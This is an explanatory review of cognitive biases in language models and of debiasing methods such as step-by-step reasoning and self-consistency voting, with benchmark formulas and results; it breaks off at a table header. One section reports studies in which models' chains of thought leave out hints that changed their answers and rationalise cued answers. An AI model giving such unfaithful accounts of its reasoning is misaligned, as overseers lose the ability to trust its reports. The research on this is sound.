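# Debiasing techniques for AI reasoning and their track record

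## What counts as a bias in a model's reasoning, and how is debiasing measured?

Large language models make some of the errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people since the 1970s. For example, people accept an operation more readily when told that 80% of patients survive than when told that 20% die, and their estimates shift towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. A cognitive bias in a language model is a systematic shift in its answers caused by something that should not affect them. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the model has a mind. Debiasing is the attempt to reduce the shift.

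*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical test question. The control prompt casts the model as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The model picks one of 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt is the same but adds a question asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A number generator supplied the 87, so it is irrelevant to how much the promotion needs. If the model's answer still moves towards 87, it shows anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate.

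A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias. Language models usually choose each next word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can yield 40% on one run and 60% on the next. This random error averages out over many runs, whereas a bias remains. Malberg and colleagues set the randomness to its minimum and averaged over 1,000 different test cases for each bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) kept the randomness, asked the model each version of each question ten times and compared the two means, which also gives a usable measurement for a single question.

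A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one whose developer has trained it to write a long chain of thought every time. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. *MindScope* (2024) used GPT-4 in this role to detect biases in 12 models. Malberg and colleagues did not use model judges to check their test questions, because such judges have biases of their own.

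Researchers have tried six main techniques: letting the model reason step by step; sampling several chains of thought and returning the most common answer (self-consistency); warning about the bias in the prompt; having a model remove the biasing material before the question is answered (prompt rewriting); having models criticise one another's answers, sometimes over several rounds of debate; and fine-tuning the model. Judging whether any of these works requires a standard for what the answer should have been.

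### Two standards of correctness

Some questions have an answer that anyone can compute. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Mahesh who is extremely smart and great at mental arithmetic, and asks whether he is more likely to be a police officer or a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. By Bayes' rule, the odds equal the ratio of police officers to medallists, multiplied by the ratio of how often each group fits the description. Suppose there are 60 living medallists, who all fit the description, and ten million police officers, of whom one in a thousand does. Then 10,000 officers fit it, and "police officer" is the better answer by about 167 to 1. In these tests, from December 2024, GPT-4o answered correctly and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly.

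The advertising budget has no such answer, since nothing in the prompt makes 40% right and 60% wrong. But a model's answers should still be invariant, meaning that two prompts with the same relevant information should get the same answer. Shaikh and colleagues applied this standard to a choice between two stocks, A and B. In one wording, stock B made a profit 70% of the time, and in the other it made a loss 30% of the time. The prompt contained nothing about stock A, so neither choice was correct, and the researchers scored only whether the preference changed. GPT-4o favoured B in the profit wording and A in the loss wording. This is a framing effect, a change of choice when the same facts are worded as gains or as losses. When the researchers varied the loss rate, GPT-4o preferred A at every rate above zero.

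A model can meet the invariance standard and still give wrong answers. For example, it might give the same wrong answer, the Fields medallist, however the question is worded and whichever profession comes first. A program that always picks option 6 would also show no anchoring or framing effect. A debiasing technique can therefore score well on paired prompts just by making the model less responsive to everything in the prompt, including relevant facts. To catch this, an evaluation needs some questions with known answers.

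Invariance also depends on someone's judgement that the two prompts are equivalent, and that judgement is sometimes doubtful. To test for risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks after a safety measure, Malberg and colleagues tell the model in the treatment prompt that a new regulation has reduced the risk of an option. They count a greater willingness to take that option as bias. But lower risk is a good reason to take it, and they note that one line of research regards the effect as rational economic behaviour. The anchoring question is open to a milder form of this objection. The experimenters know that the 87 is arbitrary but don't tell the model, and a human manager might reasonably take such a question as a hint about what the company has in mind.

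The computable standard also has weaknesses. In the benchmark's loss-aversion test, the model chooses between a sure gain of *a* and a coin flip that either wins λ*a* or loses *a*, with λ above 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the flip as the better option in expectation, but its expected value is (λ − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds *a* only when λ is above 3. Logic also doesn't require a chooser to maximise expected money. A preference for the sure gain is evidence of the model's attitude to risk, and whether it counts as an error depends on the norm used to judge it.

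### Scoring the shift

For questions with a numbered answer scale, Kraishan uses a signed bias score:

*s* = *k* × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, so *n* − 1 is the largest possible shift on the scale, and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction of the human bias. Suppose that on the budget question, which has 11 options, the model's mean choice is option 5.0 on the control prompt and option 6.6 on the treatment prompt with a high anchor. That anchor would pull people's answers up, so *k* = +1 and *s* = 1.6/10 = 0.16. A low anchor would pull them down, so *k* = −1, and a drop from 5.0 to 3.4 also gives 0.16. The score ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means that the irrelevant feature did not change the mean answer.

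The bias magnitude is the absolute value of this score, which measures the size of the shift regardless of direction. The two measures can differ when averaged over questions. If a model scores +0.2 on half of them and −0.2 on the other half, its mean signed score is zero and its mean magnitude is 0.2. Similar cancellation happens in practice because recent models often lean in the opposite direction from humans. Kraishan tested seven models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 lines and found a mean signed score of +0.163 for anchoring and −0.336 for framing. The average of these two figures is about −0.09, which suggests little bias, while the average of their absolute values is 0.25. (The result comes from a single preprint with only five questions per bias, so the exact values are uncertain.) Signed scores can also make a debiasing technique look more effective than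 it is, since a technique that changes a score from +0.16 to −0.16 leaves the magnitude unchanged.

Magnitude also has a weakness, because it counts noise as bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose options at random. Its average signed score was correctly zero, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 language models tested (0.32 to 0.41). Comparing averages of repeated answers reduces this problem but does not remove it. On an 11-option scale, the formula above gives a random chooser an average magnitude of about 0.36 when comparing single answers and about 0.11 when comparing means of ten. Real models' answers vary far less than that, but a small magnitude is still hard to interpret without knowing how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

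Studies also use different formulas. Malberg and colleagues divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan divides it by the length of the scale. On a seven-point scale, a move from 2 to 4 scores 0.50 by the first method and a move from 5 to 7 scores 0.29, but both score 0.33 by the second. Comparing scores from the two papers therefore cannot show that models have improved.

In many tests, the model makes a choice instead of giving a score. The natural measure for these tests is the consistency rate, the share of judgements that stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the prompt is changed. Suppose a model judge compares 100 pairs of essays, then compares them again with the order of each pair reversed. If it prefers the same essay both times in 83 pairs, its consistency rate is 83%. A judge that always preferred the first essay would have an extreme position bias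 and a rate of 0%, while one that chose at random would have a rate near 50%. The rate does not show the direction of a bias. Random error also lowers it, so the useful comparison is with the same judge's rate when the prompt is repeated unchanged.

### A benchmark of 30,000 tests

The budget question comes from the same collection as Kraishan's questions. Malberg and colleagues started from a published chart of 188 human biases and ranked them by how many management publications mention them. They dropped three that they saw no way to test on a language model and two near-duplicates, then took the 30 highest. For each bias they wrote a control template and a treatment template, with gaps for the details. GPT-4o generated eight manager positions in each of 25 industry groups and a decision for each manager, and the researchers read all 200 scenarios. GPT-4o then filled in the templates five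 times per scenario and bias, which makes 30 × 200 × 5 = 30,000 tests. Where both templates had the same gap, the program filled it once and copied the text across, so that the wording of control and treatment didn't differ by accident.

The researchers checked 300 of the tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. Models could reason freely before choosing an option. To offset position bias, the researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

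A few of the 30 biases do not fit the pattern of one prompt with a cue and one without. For status-quo bias, both prompts label an option as the current state of affairs, but each labels a different option, and a model shows the bias if its choice follows the label. For the illusion of control, any estimate above a stated success rate of 50% counts as bias. For the planning fallacy, the treatment prompt adds real evidence that similar projects overran, and a model shows the bias if it changes its time estimate too little. A shift near zero therefore indicates bias rather than its absence, so averaging magnitudes over the whole collection mixes in a test where a larger shift can be better.

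The 20 models, all 2024 versions, included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Haiku. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of them. Averaged over the models, anchoring scored 0.39 and the framing effect 0.41, both in the human direction. Status-quo bias and the disposition effect (selling investments that have risen while keeping those that have fallen) scored strongly negative. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size or general ability and how biased it was. Other researchers group biases differently. *CogBias* (2026), for instance, sorts 11 categories into four families.

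### Forty-five models and eight biases

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) covers the most models, with over 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Psychologists helped write 220 scenario templates for eight biases. A program filled each template in 25 ways, and the researchers presented each resulting scenario at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. Each model answered the full set at least once, and 20 answered it at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Software then classified each free-text response as biased, unbiased or unrelated, based on which option it endorsed.

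A model's susceptibility is the share of its responses classified as biased. Susceptibility ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. All 45 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so they are several generations behind those of late 2026.

These percentages measure something different from a signed score. The study had no control prompts, so it cannot separate answers caused by the biasing feature from answers the model would have given anyway. The labels are also disputable. In one question, the model has to say which of two differently dressed men is more likely to be the photographer. Gemma 2 9B chose the casually dressed man with tattoos, and the researchers classed this as biased because either man could be the photographer. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, then by Bayes' rule the "biased"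 answer is also the more probable one. The 45 models did worst on this bias, representativeness, and the scoring may explain some of that result.

Knipper and colleagues report that models above 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure equals the gap in percentage points between o4-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which differ in many ways besides size. The Qwen2.5 family, which comes in seven sizes, allows a better comparison. Its susceptibility falls from 57.3% at half a billion parameters to 40.5% at 3 billion, 33.7% at 14 billion and 30.6% at 32 billion, with no further drop at 72 billion. Across all the models tested, size accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores for interpretation bias and less for each of the other seven biases. Training as a reasoning model noticeably affected framing bias but had very little effect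 on the others, and changing the temperature reliably affected only confirmation bias.

The effect of prompt detail differed much more between biases. Level 1 is a bare question. Level 2 adds context and states the task clearly, level 3 splits the task into subtasks, level 4 describes the qualities of a good answer, and level 5 gives true background information about the scenario. The table shows the models' average susceptibility at three of these levels.

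| Bias | What the biased answer does | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | stays close to a number mentioned earlier | 38.9% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| Availability | judges risk by a vivid example | 27.8% | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| Confirmation | keeps to a first belief despite contrary signs | 13.0% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Framing | prefers the option with the positive wording | 52.7% | 43.9% | 45.1% |
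| Interpretation | reads a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event | 44.5% | 39.5% | 36.0% |
| Overattribution | blames character and ignores circumstances | 33.3% | 47.7% | 46.1% |
| Prospect theory | refuses a favourable gamble to avoid a possible loss | 45.8% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Representativeness | goes by resemblance to a type | 55.8% | 49.8% | 51.5% |
| All eight | | 39.0% | 35.6% | 34.5% |

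Availability bias fell by half, while anchoring hardly changed. Overattribution got worse by 14.4 points between levels 1 and 3, considerably more than the 8.8 that Knipper and colleagues report in their abstract. They suspect that the extra detail drew the models' attention to the parts of the scenario that lead to the error. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement in other biases came from the added detail, because the prompts at levels 3 and 4 often included a request to be objective, accurate and fair, which is itself a debiasing technique.

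## Does reasoning step by step make a model less biased?

The argument that step-by-step reasoning should reduce bias comes from psychology. Dual-process theories divide human thinking into fast, automatic judgement (System 1) and slow, effortful reasoning (System 2). On this view, biases such as anchoring and framing come from System 1, and people avoid them when System 2 corrects the first impression. In anchoring, for example, someone who hears a number before making an estimate starts from that number and adjusts away from it, and adjusts further with more effort.

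Step-by-step reasoning in a language model seems similar to deliberation in people. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. If it has to give the answer first, it can do only a small, fixed amount of computation for it. If it first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, it can record intermediate results and use them in later steps, which helps a great deal with mathematics and programming. If the chain also works the way deliberation is supposed to work in people, the model's bias should shrink as the chain gets longer.

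But the biasing cue stays in the model's input while it generates each step. The cue may therefore determine the answer from the start, and the reasoning may only justify it. This rival account goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Some prompts began with worked examples whose correct answer was always option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, even though the models reasoned step by step.

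The cue was systematically absent from the chains of thought. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a cue, it explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football and answered that the sentence was plausible. When a cue pointed to the other answer, it said that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf and answered that the sentence was not plausible.

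In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed a reasoning model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Such tests show that a chain of thought can leave out a cue that influenced the answer. Finding out whether reasoning weakens or strengthens that influence requires comparing similar models with and without reasoning.

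### Bias and the amount of reasoning

Kraishan made this comparison in October 2026 with 30 scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, which he chose before querying any model. He paired four reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Reasoning cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3, so he compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which were also trained differently. He requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and collected ten answers to each version of each question, for a total of 12,350 calls.

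The limits mostly failed to control how much the models reasoned. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens they used and how much larger each reasoning model's bias magnitude was than its counterpart's.

| Reasoning model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 | Difference in bias magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 | about +0.03 |
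| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 | +0.056 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 | +0.015 |

Claude stayed within the token limits but rarely came near the higher ones. The service that relayed the requests converted all three nonzero limits for GPT-5.1 to the same amount of reasoning, about a paragraph. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limits. At 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's went over. Kraishan therefore left out the zero-limit runs of these two models and used actual token counts to measure the effect of more reasoning.

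In all four families the reasoning model was slightly more biased, though none of the differences was statistically reliable. The average difference was +0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). If reasoning had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time (*p* = .157). The non-reasoning models in the last three families had bias magnitudes between 0.24 and 0.29, so even the favourable end of the interval, −0.010, would be a reduction of only about 4%. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely on questions of this kind.

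No model's bias magnitude fell reliably as it used more tokens either. Claude was the only model whose reasoning tokens rose from zero as the limit increased, and its bias magnitude changed by +0.003 with each doubling of tokens (*p* = .259). GPT-5.1's magnitude rose by 0.008 per doubling (*p* = .018), but it used either no reasoning tokens or around 117, so this is another comparison of reasoning on and off. The result for Qwen3 is much less certain because the data are noisy. One analysis gave a fall of 0.066 per doubling (*p* = .213), which would be over a fifth of its bias, while another gave a slight rise.

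### Which biases the models showed

The average over six biases hides large differences between them. Kraishan found these mean signed scores across the seven models and all the reasoning limits. The *p*-values are corrected for testing six biases at once.

| Bias | Mean signed score | 95% interval | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
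| Escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing course) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

Only anchoring ran in the same direction as it does in humans. Framing was reversed, and the reversal was statistically reliable. Escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion were also reversed in every model, but the study had only five questions on each, too few to establish that the reversal would hold for other questions about the same bias.

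Using questions from the same collection, Malberg and colleagues had found that framing biased models in the same direction as it biases humans. Kraishan used newer models, a small sample of the questions and averages of ten answers instead of single ones, and he could not say which of these explains the difference. He suggests that developers' training for sensible-looking answers has made the models overcorrect for the bias, but he did not test this.

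With each doubling of reasoning tokens, the signed score fell by 0.006 for Claude (*p* = .018) and by 0.010 for GPT-5.1 (*p* = .010). Both scores were already negative on average, so more reasoning moved them further from zero as well as from the human pattern.

Some of that drift may be sound reasoning. Kraishan notes that a chooser who maximised expected money would show the same reversal on the loss-aversion questions. A model that worked out the expected values and followed them would therefore get a higher bias score. Loss aversion also has by far the largest scores of the six, so it strongly affects the average magnitude.

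Anchoring is less open to this objection. Anchoring scores ranged from +0.11 in the Qwen3 thinking model to +0.20 in Claude without reasoning, which might suggest that reasoning helps a little. But Kraishan found no reliable link between tokens and bias for any of the six biases individually.

Kraishan also tried a simpler remedy, adding a line that told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell by 0.015, about a tenth of its average size, or less than a sixth of one option on an 11-option scale. It fell on all five questions and in five of the seven models, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .057). A test that counts only the direction of the change on each question gives *p* = .063, the lowest value possible with five questions, so it could not have reached significance. He points out that restating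 the anchor lowered the score on every question, whereas more reasoning did not move it. Since both findings rest on the same five questions and neither effect is reliable, they do not show that restating works better.

The study has other limits. Its results don't cover chains longer than about 3,400 tokens. The token counts leave out any working that a model wrote in its visible answer, so a "non-reasoning" model may have done some reasoning. The study is also a single preprint, and all its calls went through one service.

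### Evidence that reasoning weakens anchoring

The best evidence on the other side concerns anchoring alone. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 draft questions, which human annotators then filtered and checked. In 60 of the 100 questions, the model first makes a comparison (does Norway have more or fewer than 2,500 fjords?) and then gives an estimate. The other 40 mention an unrelated number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, before asking for an estimate, such as a pelican's weight. The researchers asked the models each version of each question 100 times, or 30 times for some of the Qwen3 tests.

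For the comparison questions, Huang and colleagues calculated an anchoring index by dividing the difference between the median answers after a high and a low anchor by the difference between the anchors. If anchors of 500 and 2,500 produced median estimates of 900 and 1,700, the index would be 800/2,000 = 0.4. Human studies usually find values between 0.4 and 0.6. The team counted a model as anchored on a question if the index was above 0.4 and the shift was statistically significant. For the unrelated numbers, they counted a model as anchored if its answers changed by more than 20% on average.

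The two reasoning models were anchored least often, Qwen3-235B on 22.0% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25.0%. GPT-4o was close behind at 27.3%, and the other eight models ranged from 34.7% to 60.5%. But those eight include models as small as half a billion parameters, and the study did not test either reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which differ by 2.3 percentage points. On the unrelated numbers, GPT-4o did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, at 12.8% against 15.0%.

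The researchers then tested whether adding reasoning would help two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The original prompt told them to answer concisely and avoid full sentences. In the new procedure, the model first set a standard to guide its thinking, then answered based on those thoughts. Llama's anchoring rate fell from 34.7% to 24.7%, the largest improvement from any method in the study, while Qwen's rose from 40.0% to 40.8%.

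With step-by-step reasoning, both models were anchored on fewer of the comparison questions but on more of the questions with unrelated numbers. The share of anchored comparison questions fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. On the questions with unrelated numbers, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen.

None of the alternatives worked consistently well. Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations lowered the overall rates slightly, to 33.3% for Llama and 37.0% for Qwen. Letting the model improve its answer in a second turn raised them to 38.4% and 48.0%. Giving the model a relevant background fact raised Llama's rate to 50.5% and left Qwen's unchanged.

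Huang and colleagues also looked for where in Llama the anchor has its effect. They corrupted the input, restored the model's internal state one layer at a time and measured how much of the original answer this recovered. On the ten anchored questions they examined, the words carrying the anchor mattered mainly in the early layers. They infer that the anchor's influence is shallow and that other information in a chain of thought can dilute it. As support, they report that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where the anchor did not sway its answer. But the cause could run the other way, since a number that strongly affects the answer is also more likely to come up in the reasoning. Kraishan's restatement test also gives some reason to doubt their interpretation, because mentioning the anchor slightly reduced its effect.

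The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues took small models that had to answer almost immediately and let them reason first. Kraishan varied how much hidden reasoning more capable models did. The first few sentences of reasoning might reduce anchoring even if several hundred more tokens add nothing.

### Option order and impossible statistics

For position bias, the existing evidence suggests that reasoning makes things worse. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. They presented every pair in both orders and estimated the position bias as

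α = ½ (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the logarithms of the odds of choosing option A, which always came first, in the two orders. Swapping the portfolios reverses the effect of their merits, which therefore cancels, and what remains is the pull of the first position. The researchers then told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The last two columns convert α into the chance of choosing option A when the portfolios are equally attractive.

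| Model | α without reasoning | α with reasoning | Chance of A without | Chance of A with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 58% | 24% |

Part of the increase arose because reasoning made the models more decisive in general, so differences in return also had a larger effect on the odds. Dividing α by the weight each model gave to expected return adjusts for this. After the adjustment, being first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of annual return to Llama without reasoning and about 14 with it. For the other three models, the adjusted effect of position grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9.

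Buchanan and Foster suggest that the chain of thought may rationalise the position bias or introduce a new dependence on earlier steps. But the test is a brief robustness check in a preprint, and they give no margins of error for the figures with reasoning. Qwen's change of sign is especially doubtful, because its α averaged −0.99 without reasoning on randomly drawn pairs of portfolios.

Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, described a plausible method and sometimes added statistics that could not be right. For example, the analyst reported a retention rate of 75% from 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval from about 73.3% to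 76.7%.

The researchers measured the analyst's influence by how far the model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst's figure, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the others averaged 82%, the analyst said 49% and the model answered 55%, the influence would be 27/33, or 0.82. A careful reader should trust the analyst less when the statistics are impossible.

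Pradhan and Goley ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off, with about 1,900 trials per condition. For every model in both modes, the analyst's influence with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the influence with valid ones. Reasoning did not make the models better at discounting bad numbers. In another of their experiments, Sonnet with reasoning on showed a somewhat larger gap, 0.64 against 0.72.

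The chains of thought show how this happened. When given the impossible retention figures, the three Claude models questioned the statistic in only 15% to 29% of cases, and when they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In one example, Sonnet called the narrow interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight and produced an estimate close to the analyst's.

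In the hint experiments, the chain of thought usually left out the cue. Here the model sometimes wrote down the problem and still followed the source, so getting a model to mention a biasing feature is not enough to remove its effect.

### Calculation mistakes and cues

Since reasoning clearly helps with mathematics, it might remove biases that come from a mistake in calculation and fail where a cue sets the starting point. Base-rate neglect is a good example of the first kind. People who make this error give too much weight to the evidence about a particular case and too little to how common each possibility is. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) lists the cab problem among its classic demonstrations. In the usual version, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Many people conclude that it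 was blue with a probability of about 80%. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

Each step is simple arithmetic, and a chain of thought lets the model do the steps in order. The advertising budget in the anchoring question can't be worked out this way, so the model has to start from some figure, and the anchor is already in the question.

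There is some evidence that reasoning step by step reduces bias. According to *CogBias*, Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that chain-of-thought prompting reduced errors in probabilistic reasoning but did not eliminate them. That result predates today's reasoning models. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices support the related idea that cues matter most when there is nothing to calculate. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the order of the options decided none of 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. These choices were made without reasoning, so they show when order matters but not how reasoning changes its effect.

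Other findings fit this pattern poorly. In Pradhan and Goley's study, checking the analyst's confidence interval required a calculation. When the claim appeared alone and the prompt asked for a statistical review, all six models tested found the flaw in the retention figures at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, they rarely looked for it, even with reasoning on, so being able to do a calculation helps only if the model recognises that it is needed.

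Knipper and colleagues' results also count against this distinction, since reasoning training helped with framing, an effect of wording, but hardly helped with representativeness, which involves ignoring base rates. The distinction might still hold, because the labels for representativeness were questionable and framing arguably involves a small calculation. A model that writes down that a 30% chance of loss means a 70% chance of profit has put both versions into the same terms. But the distinction is not yet a reliable guide to where reasoning will help, because it needs these adjustments after the fact.

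Conjunction questions raise a further problem, because models may already know the answers to the famous ones. In the standard example, a woman called Linda was concerned with social justice as a student, and people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered version in which the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement, so the second is certain. The paper cites the solution by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium".

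*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for a model called Jev. It chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original conjunction problem and incorrectly in all 500 trials of an edited version that tested the same rule. Whatever method Jev uses, its perfect score on the original is little evidence that it can apply that rule. To test whether reasoning corrects calculation mistakes, researchers would need to give the same model newly written base-rate and conjunction problems with reasoning on and off.

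## Does sampling many answers and voting cancel a bias?

Self-consistency runs the same prompt through a model many times. Each run can produce a different chain of thought and answer, and a program then returns the most common final answer. Unlike in a debate between models, no run receives another's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a well-known result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM 540B, an early large model, solved 56.5% of them with a single chain of thought and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

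Voting helps when a model makes a different mistake in each sample, because the wrong answers are spread out while the right ones match. But an anchor or loaded wording in the prompt is present in every run, so it can push all the samples in the same direction even though each uses fresh random numbers.

### The mathematics of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability *p*. A vote over nine independent samples is right if at least five of them are, which has probability

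*P* = Σ *C*(9, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ

where *k* runs from 5 to 9 and *C*(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* samples are right. A 60% chance per sample becomes 73% after the vote, and a 40% chance becomes 27%. With 101 samples the figures are about 98% and 2%. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of the method, but that holds only when the right answer is already the model's most likely one.

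The same formula applies to a biased choice with no right answer. Suppose a model is evenly split between two investments, and a cue raises the chance of choosing the first from 50% to 60%. With a vote over nine samples, the cue raises that chance from 50% to 73%, more than double the original effect. If the model instead strongly prefers one investment and the cue lowers the chance of choosing it from 90% to 80%, the chance after voting falls only from 99.9% to 98%. Voting therefore reduces a cue's effect when the model has a strong preference and amplifies it when the choice is close. Option order also mattered most for close choices in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test.

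With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the samples, as long as no wrong answer gets as many. If 30% of a model's samples are right and the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, a large vote will almost certainly return the right answer. If 30% are right but 40% give the same wrong answer, a large vote will almost certainly return that wrong answer.

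For numerical estimates, the usual way to combine samples is to average them. An anchored estimate has three parts:

estimate = unanchored mean + shift from the anchor + random error

Averaging *n* independent samples divides the standard deviation of the random error by √*n* and leaves the other two parts unchanged. Suppose a model's estimates for the question about Norway's fjords average 1,300 without an anchor and 1,700 after a question that mentions 2,500. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 300, averages of nine have a standard deviation of 100 but still centre on 1,700. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from 1,300 falls from 500 to about 412, and would fall only to 400 with unlimited samples.

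Averaging can make estimates more accurate without reducing the bias. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, such as rough calculations of large quantities. Combining repeated answers, within one model or across all three, reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. This shows that random error can be large, but the tasks had no planted anchor, so they didn't test whether combining answers reduces anchoring.

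The anchoring studies by Kraishan and by Huang and colleagues are more informative because both combined repeated answers in their measurements. The anchoring they reported remained after this step.

### Reasoning makes errors agree more

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model's wrong answers coincide. The study used Qwen3 because users can turn its reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. This avoids the usual problem that reasoning and non-reasoning models were also trained differently. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode, and four other open models answered each question eight times. This produced 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

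The measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical:

collision index = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the question and *n*ₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer *a* appears among them. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, and of those six answers, four are 12 and two are 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) ≈ 0.47. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if all six were different. Althoubi averaged the index over the questions with at least two wrong answers.

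The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and the other three sets contain mathematics problems.

| Question set | Answer format | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
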